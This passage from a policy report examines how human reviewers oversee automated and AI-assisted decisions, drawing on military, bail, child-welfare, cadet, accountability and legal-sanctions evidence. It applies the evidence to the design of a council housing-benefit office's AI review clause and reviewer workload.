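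Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing Patriot's default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said crews trained through rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. Navy doctrine favoured human decisions. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, and a 1991 manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty.

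The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of these incidents, an operator confirmed the attack on a track that the system had wrongly identified, so the human check failed to catch the error.

In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

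Two cases cannot show which default is safer. The comparison does not count the decisions each service got right, and the incidents took place 15 years apart in different conflicts. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's displays and software as well as its protocols. But the cases do show that a person who makes the final decision can either pass on a machine's error or replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

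Under the Navy manual, crews also had to assume, if time ran out, that an aircraft without the correct identification signal was an enemy. An office also needs a rule for running out of time, but it can be much gentler, such as continuing to pay an existing claimant until someone has read the file.

### Kentucky's recommendations on bail

Bail decisions are better evidence than famous accidents because judges make thousands of them under the same written rule. After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, describes the case and can give the defendant's risk level from a checklist. The judge decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay to be released.

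From 8 June 2011, a state law recommended release without payment for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) covers about 131,000 of these decisions, made from March 2011 to June 2013. Judges already had access to the risk levels before the law, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant. Even so, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, release without payment rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from a base of 31%. For defendants just below the high-risk threshold, the increase was 7.6 points from a base of 16%. Some judges may have started to consider risk levels only when the law required it, and adjusting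 for this reduces the 7.6-point increase to 6.2 points.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame if a defendant was later rearrested. This explanation fits the data, though court records cannot show what the judges were thinking. The figures imply that judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to it.

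A 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that release without payment rose 13 points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's data stop in 2013, so they cannot show the full decline. An employer that measures how reviewers respond to a new instruction should therefore measure again a year or two later.

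Some recommendations have hardly any effect on decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool that the state had introduced in 2020.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, an override could require a second person's agreement. Call screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, calculated by a model from administrative records about the family. In the early version, the system labelled a report a "mandatory" investigation if a child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home. A screener needed a supervisor's approval to close such a report.

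A technical fault then created a test that would have been unethical to run deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions on about 11,800 reports up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the system labelled mandatory, so they overrode about a third of these labels despite the extra step. They overrode mistaken labels somewhat more often, investigating 57% of those reports. They did much better when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

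A score is "mistaken" here if the model would not have produced it from correct data, so a mistaken score does not prove that a child was safe or in danger. But staff had apparently noticed real problems that the score missed. When social workers visited the families in that middle group, they accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others.

Staff were less good at noticing false alarms. More than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation, and below the top of the scale, staff showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. This matters for the housing-benefit office because its reviewers read proposed refusals and so mostly look for false alarms.

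Green, who doubts that most human reviewers catch errors, treats Allegheny as an exception, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest possible reasons. Staff could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, had time to do so, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test these explanations separately. The explanation about prior experience should worry employers whose newest reviewers have never done the work without AI. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up study of the county, found that senior screeners persistently sent reports for investigation at higher rates, so the result also depended on who took the call.

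Staff continued to override the tool. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they agreed with 61% of its automatic recommendations to investigate, according to the *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), published by the county's Department of Human Services. The county has since added a default against investigating some low-risk reports about older children. Supervisors regularly override both this default and the one to investigate, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

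The newer *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) tested a weaker instruction. A large county in the western United States introduced a similar score in December 2021 and told the leaders of its screening teams to treat it as one more piece of information. For technical reasons, only teams that met in the morning could see the score, so the study compared morning and afternoon decisions, using about 130,000 observations. Teams with the score investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive response. The effects were small, faded over time and did not extend to high-risk reports. The researchers also lacked precise records of which earlier reports teams had handled in the morning, so the comparison is less reliable than the number of observations suggests.

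In the county, a team of up to four people has one hour for up to four reports. On busy days, the lead supervisor decides any remaining reports alone. Whether a team discusses a family's report or the supervisor decides it alone may therefore depend on how many other reports came in that day.

### Cadets and wrong advice

Skill and training could also affect how reviewers respond to AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After they answered, an AI system or a human analyst usually gave them advice, and they could then change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all university-educated and aged 25 or under,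 who had done the same task in 2022.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to verify the answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the risk from each piece of wrong advice was higher. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate this risk at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

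According to the study, both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and keeping that answer isn't a rejection of advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

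The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when told that their adviser had undergone extensive testing, and 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The public made almost no distinction. So it may be worth giving reviewers a system's error rate on their kind of case, if they have been taught how to use that figure.

Military training is only one possible reason for the cadets' better results. They were volunteers, they took part three years after the public did, and they got 77% correct in practice rounds, against the public's 52%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but they did not randomly assign people to West Point. Judging a wing in seven seconds is also a very different task from reading a tenancy agreement.

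### What to tell the reviewer

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that connects many of these findings. They judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have the relevant information, spot it and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the time she has.

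The framework includes a template on which an organisation records who oversees a system, when they should step in, how they escalate a case and how they document their reasons. The researchers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers did not measure whether organisations that use the template make fewer errors, so it is a good set of questions but not yet a proven method.

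A reviewer first needs evidence that does not come from the AI. Staff in Allegheny had the call and the records, and the cadets could look at the aircraft. The instruction "Check the agreement or the landlord's letter for the date the tenancy ended" tells a benefits reviewer what to look for and where, which "Review the summary" does not. If the AI's summary is the only source for a fact, she cannot check that fact, and the policy should forbid any refusal that depends on it.

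She also needs to know what to do with the result. If the document contradicts the output, she should override the output. If two documents contradict each other, more reading may not help, so she should escalate the case to someone who can ask the claimant or the landlord. If she finds no clear answer, the policy has to specify which side gets the benefit of the doubt, because otherwise one reviewer will refuse such claims and another will pay them.

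The policy should specify whether the time limit is an average or a maximum. An average of 12 minutes lets a reviewer spend 5 minutes on a simple claim and 30 on a difficult one, whereas a maximum of 12 minutes would make her stop before she had finished the difficult claim. It should also state what happens to a claim that she has not finished by the end of the day.

An employer can make overrides easier or harder by giving reviewers more or less authority. A Kentucky judge needed only a few words to override, while an Allegheny screener sometimes needed a supervisor's approval. These decisions are too different to show how much requiring approval mattered. In principle, though, it makes sense to require approval for the more dangerous overrides, as Allegheny did for closing a report about a child at high risk. In a benefits office, a reviewer should be able to stop a refusal on her own,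 but should need a colleague's agreement to make a decision harsher than the caseworker proposed.

### Override records as evidence

A judge could satisfy Kentucky's law with the words "flight risk", but no one could learn from them what the judge knew about the defendant. A useful record of an override includes what the AI produced, what the reviewer decided, and the document and page she based her decision on. It takes less than a minute to write, for example, "Summary gives 3 May as end of tenancy; landlord's letter, page 2, gives 3 June."

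Such notes can reveal a fault that no single case would. If 15 of the 24 overrides in a fortnight concern dates in scanned letters, the assistant probably reads scanned dates badly. Penhale can then ban that use and allow the others. If reviewers wrote only "disagreed with AI" each time, she would know that something might be wrong, but not what.

The records can also show that reviewers apply different standards. Suppose one reviewer overrides 4 outputs in 150 cases and another overrides 18. The second may have had harder cases, or the first may be missing errors. Penhale could give both reviewers the same 20 cases, which would take four extra hours at 12 minutes a case, and discuss any disagreements with them. It might then need to clarify its instructions rather than reprimand a reviewer.

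An override record doesn't show the errors that a reviewer missed, so the office would still need planted errors and the results of appeals. It could also borrow from the West Point experiment, in which participants answered before they saw the advice. A reviewer could read the original documents and enter "refuse" or "pay" before she opens the AI summary. The office could then count how often she changed her decision after reading the summary, and check a few of those cases to see whether the new decision was better.

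### Testing the housing-benefit clause

The council's clause on AI is more detailed than most of the policies that reviewers work under, but a reviewer checking a proposed refusal would still find several gaps in it.

| What the reviewer asks | What the clause tells her | What the council should add |
|---|---|---|
| What do I check, and against what? | Read the original documents first and any AI summary afterwards | Find the fact that justifies the refusal in an original document. If no document supports it, the refusal cannot go ahead |
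| When do I override or escalate? | Escalate a conflict between documents that she cannot resolve the same day | Override any output that an original document contradicts. If the evidence remains unclear, do not refuse until someone has asked the claimant |
| How much time do I have? | Nothing | An average of 12 minutes, with no maximum for a single case |
| What may I change? | Any AI output, without permission | The caseworker's proposed decision too, if the change favours the claimant. A harsher decision needs a second reviewer |
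| How do I record disagreement? | Note the reason in the file | Enter the output, the decision, the document and the page in a log that all reviewers and the accountable owner can read |

The clause leaves an easily missed gap in the reviewer's authority. It lets the reviewer override "any AI output", but it also forbids the AI to recommend a refusal, so the refusal is the caseworker's proposal rather than an AI output. Read literally, the clause lets the reviewer correct a date in the summary but not stop the refusal that depends on it. Whether the reviewer stops it anyway may depend on how confident they are.

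The clause escalates unresolved conflicts to the appeals officer. If she decides that the landlord's letter is more reliable than the claimant's, and the claimant appeals, she may have to judge her own decision. The council should send these cases to someone else or have a different officer hear the appeal.

### Sixty hours for 120 hours of work

The clause also depends on reviewers having time to read every file. Suppose the council takes over a neighbouring district's claims, and the enlarged office proposes to refuse, reduce or stop benefit in 600 cases a week. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them takes 120 hours. The office's two reviewers each have 30 hours a week for this work, enough for 300 cases in total.

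If the policy does not cover the other 300 files, the reviewers will have to decide how to handle them. They might skim every file in six minutes, read whichever files arrive first, or pick the short ones. They could still sign all 600. The council has better options, but each has a drawback.

| Choice | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Add two reviewers with 30 hours each | 60 more paid hours a week, plus training |
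| Cut the review to six minutes | Half the reading time, so the policy must drop some checks |
| Review the most harmful decisions and a sample of the rest | Most errors in the unsampled cases take effect |
| Hold every case until someone has reviewed it | The backlog grows by 300 cases a week |
| Use AI in only half of the cases, and review only those | Caseworkers lose the time that the assistant saved them |

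Adding reviewers is the simplest choice if the council can afford it. The council can honestly cut the time to six minutes only if it also decides what reviewers can leave out. Reviewers who stop reading the original documents lose the main advantage that staff in Allegheny had.

A claimant whose benefit the office wants to stop keeps receiving it while she waits for a decision, which costs the council money but does her no immediate harm. A new claimant receives nothing until the reviewers decide her case. After four weeks the backlog would reach 1,200 cases, and the two reviewers would need another four weeks to clear them even if no new cases arrived.

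The last choice in the table, dropping AI, deserves more attention than it would usually get because it can save time overall. If the assistant saves a caseworker 10 minutes on a case but makes a 12-minute review necessary, the office loses two minutes. Dropping AI from 300 such cases would take caseworkers 50 more hours and save reviewers 60. However, the current clause requires a second person to read every refusal, whether or not anyone used AI, and the council may want this to ensure that refusals are fair. In that case, dropping the assistant would not save any review time.

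Prioritising reviews by the severity of the decision is probably the best use of 60 hours. Suppose that 200 of the 600 cases are refusals or complete stops and 400 are reductions. Reviewing all 200 takes 40 hours. The remaining 20 hours cover 100 reductions, or one in four. The claims system should choose these at random so that reviewers cannot favour easy files. If 5% of the reductions contain an error, about 20 a week are wrong, and about 15 of these will take effect without a review. The office should therefore state in each letter which figure and document the reduction relies on, so that the claimant can spot a mistake.

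The council would have to rewrite two other parts of the clause. The clause currently requires review of every reduction, so staff would break it 300 times a week under the new arrangement. Under the clause, the reviewer must also alert Penhale if she finds the same AI error in three claims within a week. With 300 reviewed cases, an error that affects only 1% of them would appear in three claims in an average week, and Penhale would keep suspending the assistant. A threshold set as a percentage of reviewed cases would work better than a fixed number.

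The estimate of 300 cases is optimistic, because if reviewers override 8% of outputs and each override takes another 10 minutes to resolve and record, the average rises to 12.8 minutes and the two reviewers can check only about 280. Reviewers can also finish the day's files fastest by agreeing with the assistant, so the office should include the extra time for overrides in their workload. When one reviewer is on leave, the other can check only 150 of the 200 refusals and stops in 30 hours. Penhale then needs either a trained stand-in for 10 hours or a rule for deciding which 50 claimants will wait.

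## Whether naming a responsible person improves decisions

Suppose one of the housing-benefit office's two reviewers is on leave, and the office sends out 50 refusals that nobody has read. One claimant loses her benefit because the assistant misread a date. If the policy states only that "the reviewer on duty is responsible for refusals", the council can blame the other reviewer, who spent all 30 of her hours on other files.

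"Responsible" could mean that the named person has to read the files, is allowed to stop a refusal, or must answer for a wrong one. If the policy does not specify which, staff may find out only after something has gone wrong.

### Doing, deciding and answering

A person does a task if she carries out the work, such as checking a date against a letter. She has authority if she can decide what happens next without asking anyone. She answers for the result if she must explain it, correct it where possible and accept any penalty. A policy can assign all three to one person or divide them among several.

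| Matter | Who does the work | Who can decide | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rent figure that the assistant copied | The caseworker compares it with the agreement | The caseworker can correct it | The caseworker |
| A proposed refusal | The reviewer reads the file | The reviewer can stop the refusal | The reviewer, for files that reach her |
| Continued use of the assistant | Caseworkers use it | Penhale can suspend it | Penhale |
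| The number of reviewers | The personnel department recruits them | The finance director sets the budget | The finance director |

Suppose the council instead made Penhale responsible for the number of reviewers but left the budget with the finance director. She would be blamed for a shortage she could not end. The finance director would have little reason to end it, because the errors would count against Penhale. Penhale might also be tempted to record skimmed files as read. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes much the same problem, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent it by requiring that overseers have authority as well as competence.

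### Experiments on accountability

People may check more carefully if they expect someone to ask how they reached a decision. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known test of this idea for automated systems. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss events the aid had missed or to follow its wrong instructions. Having to answer for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not reduce these errors.

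Decisions made with the aid left plenty of room for improvement. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a related experiment with 80 students, half of whom had the aid. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the researchers had told them that their other instruments were always accurate.

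The 2000 result suggests that an employer should think about what the named person answers for. Whatever title the policy gives a council's reviewer, she answers for her speed if the council judges her by the number of claims she clears.

Experienced airline pilots did not respond as the students had. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots on simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The pilots may also have felt so accountable already that the experiment could add little.

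Later studies are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of AI in hiring in which emphasising that users were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did.

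One possible explanation is that a reminder of responsibility has no consequences if nobody will ask about the decision. Oregon's sentence for reviewers, "If this is wrong, it's on me", may have the same weakness. Few studies seem to have directly replicated the 2000 experiment with current AI systems. An employer could do so by telling a random half of its reviewers that they will have to justify a sample of their decisions, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

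### An AI system on the organisation chart

Some employers now describe an AI agent as an employee, which makes it less obvious who answers for its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance departments, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows.

About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to an experiment and analysed the results of 813 who took part. Each manager had 20 minutes to check up to five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers checked budgets, and personnel managers checked job descriptions. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to be told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, from an AI employee called ALEX-3 whom they supervised, or from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all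 three versions, and the manager always had to sign them off.

Across all 813 managers, the description had no significant effect on any of the main outcomes, but it did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart.

| Managers in organisations that list AI agents | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of checking, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
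| Requested a further review | 50% | About 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

Managers' accuracy scores went up for finding errors and down for flagging correct text. The scores fell by about 16% when managers thought an AI employee had written the drafts. The scores did not fall similarly when managers thought a person had written the drafts, so the word "employee" alone does not explain the result.

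The increase in requests for further review is harder to judge. The experiment rewarded managers who requested a review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and penalised those who requested one after catching more. A manager who knew that she had checked badly was therefore right to ask. But in a real office someone has to handle these requests, and the housing-benefit reviewers already have twice as much work as they can do.

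Wiles and colleagues explain the results with an older distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve something, and real authority, which comes from having the information and initiative to control it. The manager kept the right to approve the budget but may have left the real decision to ALEX-3. One manager they interviewed said of an AI mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". An employer cannot penalise the technology, so when a manager thinks this way, nobody has a reason to check its work.

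These findings come from a preliminary draft, and a result that appears only in a subgroup deserves caution. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in organisations that listed AI agents, only about 60 of those managers received each version of the story. Organisations that put AI on their charts may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, although industry, company size and managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. Three of the four researchers work at a research institute of the consulting firm BCG.

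They recommend pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting standards for review. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Every manager was already the person signing off, and some still checked less carefully. A simpler precaution would be to keep AI systems off the organisation chart and list the person who answers for each one.

### Forecasts and directives on a shrimp farm

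An AI forecast can also complicate a manager's authority by giving workers grounds to disagree. In *LLMs, Compliance, and Decision-Making in Organizations*, Chen (2026) registered a field experiment on this at a large shrimp farm in China. Managers tell workers when to harvest each pond, and both receive the same AI recommendations. For randomly selected ponds, workers can also ask a chatbot to explain the recommendation. The main outcome is whether each day's harvest decision follows the manager's instruction.

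The registration gives no results for the experiment, which was due to end on 1 November 2026. It lists 12 clusters and 67 observations, although daily records from even 12 ponds over four months would produce well over a thousand observations. If there are only 12 ponds, disease in one or two could distort the comparison.

Whatever the results, the experiment can show the effect of the chatbot but not of the forecasts, because all the workers see the forecasts. Following the manager is also different from deciding well, because a worker who ignores a mistaken directive may save the harvest. The experiment also does not vary who is held responsible for a bad harvest. A worker who would lose pay for disobeying might follow the manager even if the chatbot had convinced her that he was wrong.

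### Lawyers who broke their firms' AI policies

Court filings are a hard test of whether naming a responsible person improves decisions, because the lawyer who signs one is already personally answerable for it. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama considered two motions, containing five false citations, that the law firm Butler Snow had filed for a former head of Alabama's prisons. Since June 2023, the firm's policy had required lawyers to get written permission from the head of their practice group before using generative AI for research, and to check the results fully.

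Matthew Reeves, a partner, knew about the limits on AI use. He asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to the drafts without getting permission or checking them. William Cranford, who had written the drafts, corrected the grammar, then signed and filed them. He did not normally check citations that his supervisors had added. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not read the other, though his name was on both. He assumed that whoever added a citation had checked it.

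The court publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the authorities that license lawyers. It released two colleagues whose names were also on the documents, because they had not written, reviewed or supervised them. It also released Butler Snow, finding that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct.

Employers should be careful about concluding from this that a policy protects them. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but the rule did not apply here because the motions concerned the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge therefore relied on the court's inherent power, which required bad faith or something close to it, and she found neither on the firm's part. The same citations in a different kind of motion could have made Butler Snow liable. The Volokh Conspiracy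 (2025), a legal blog, quotes from a bankruptcy case in which another firm had also had an AI policy since June 2023. That firm conceded that it was responsible for its lawyers' conduct under the equivalent bankruptcy rule.

Two New York courts penalised firms that had rules on AI. In one case, *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a lawyer who had joined the bar 14 months earlier wrote a brief containing invented cases. She denied using AI and said she had copied from another lawyer's brief without checking it, but the judge was not convinced. Her supervisor said that any use of AI would have broken the rules in the firm's handbook. But he admitted that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff", and the judge held that he therefore could not properly supervise her use of the firm's AI research tool. The supervisor also conceded that the handbook might have a gap,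 since its AI rules did not cover copying from a brief that someone else had written with AI.

In *Landberg v. City of New York*, decided in June 2026, a lawyer admitted breaking his firm's policy, which required him to review and confirm AI-assisted research personally. The appeals court sanctioned both him and the firm (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). The judges also criticised the defendants' lawyers for not alerting them to the false citations, according to *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys’ Faulty Reliance* (Flanagan, 2026).

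| Case | Lawyer who added the false material | Supervisor | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral | The same; the lawyer who signed also received it | Released |
| *Cassata* | $1,000 fine | $1,000 fine | $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs |
| *Landberg* | $8,000 | No separate penalty reported | $2,500 |

Courts can also penalise supervisors. In April 2026 a federal judge fined a California lawyer primarily for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) described such a fine as apparently rare.

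In *Johnson v. Dunn*, having more lawyers' names on the motions did not lead to any checks. Each of the three lawyers relied on another, and the court found that nobody had made sure the motions were true. Their firm, Butler Snow, had a policy that specified who could approve the use of ChatGPT, but its lawyers did not all understand that a junior lawyer must check what a partner adds. The firm told the court that it needed to make this duty clear, and promised a new procedure to confirm every citation before filing. That procedure would work even if a lawyer hid her use of AI, as an intern did in Judge Neals's chambers.

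Training does not remove the problem either. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reported that the law firm told a New York court about AI errors in one of its filings. The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and it tracks completion. Under its policy, failing to verify the output independently is a violation.

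However, court records cannot show how often naming a responsible person works, because they leave out lawyers who find an invented citation and delete it. The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* argued that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would be fewer cases to cite. She may be right that small fines are too weak, but the number of cases cannot establish this, because it also depends on how often lawyers use AI. If lawyers used AI in ten times as many filings and the share with invented citations fell by half, courts would still see five times as many filings with invented citations.

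### When a name changes behaviour

Naming someone is most likely to help if she knows before she starts that a particular person will ask how she made the decision. The 2000 experiment supports this fairly well for accuracy, though it used students and an old kind of automation. The results from the pilots suggest that naming someone will help less when staff already take pride in their work, and the hiring study suggests that a reminder alone will do little.

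The council could therefore specify that a reviewer's name on a refusal confirms that she found the fact justifying it in an original document. Each week Penhale could choose three files at random from each reviewer and ask her to point to the page where she found the fact. At ten minutes a file, this would take an hour a week for two reviewers. If a reviewer had skipped the original documents in 10% of her files, and Penhale's question always revealed this, he would have a 72% chance of finding at least one such file within four weeks. Research on security policies suggests that a good chance of detection improves compliance more than a severe penalty does.

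Naming a responsible person does little to improve a decision if she learns of her role only after an error, has no time to check, or does not understand the tool, like the supervisor in *Cassata*. It also does little if three people sign and each relies on the others. The council should give each check to one person or, if it wants two people to check, give them different things to look for.

Naming a responsible person can help after an error, even if it did not prevent the error. In *Cassata*, the firm had to pay towards the costs that its lawyer's brief had caused the other side. The claimant whose date the assistant misread needs someone who can restore her benefit that day, and Penhale can do this before anyone has worked out who or what caused the mistake.

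Penhale should also answer for the unread refusals. She knew about the leave and could have arranged a stand-in or held the claims back, whereas the reviewer on duty did not have time to read another 50 files. If the council had refused Penhale both options, whoever refused them should answer instead.
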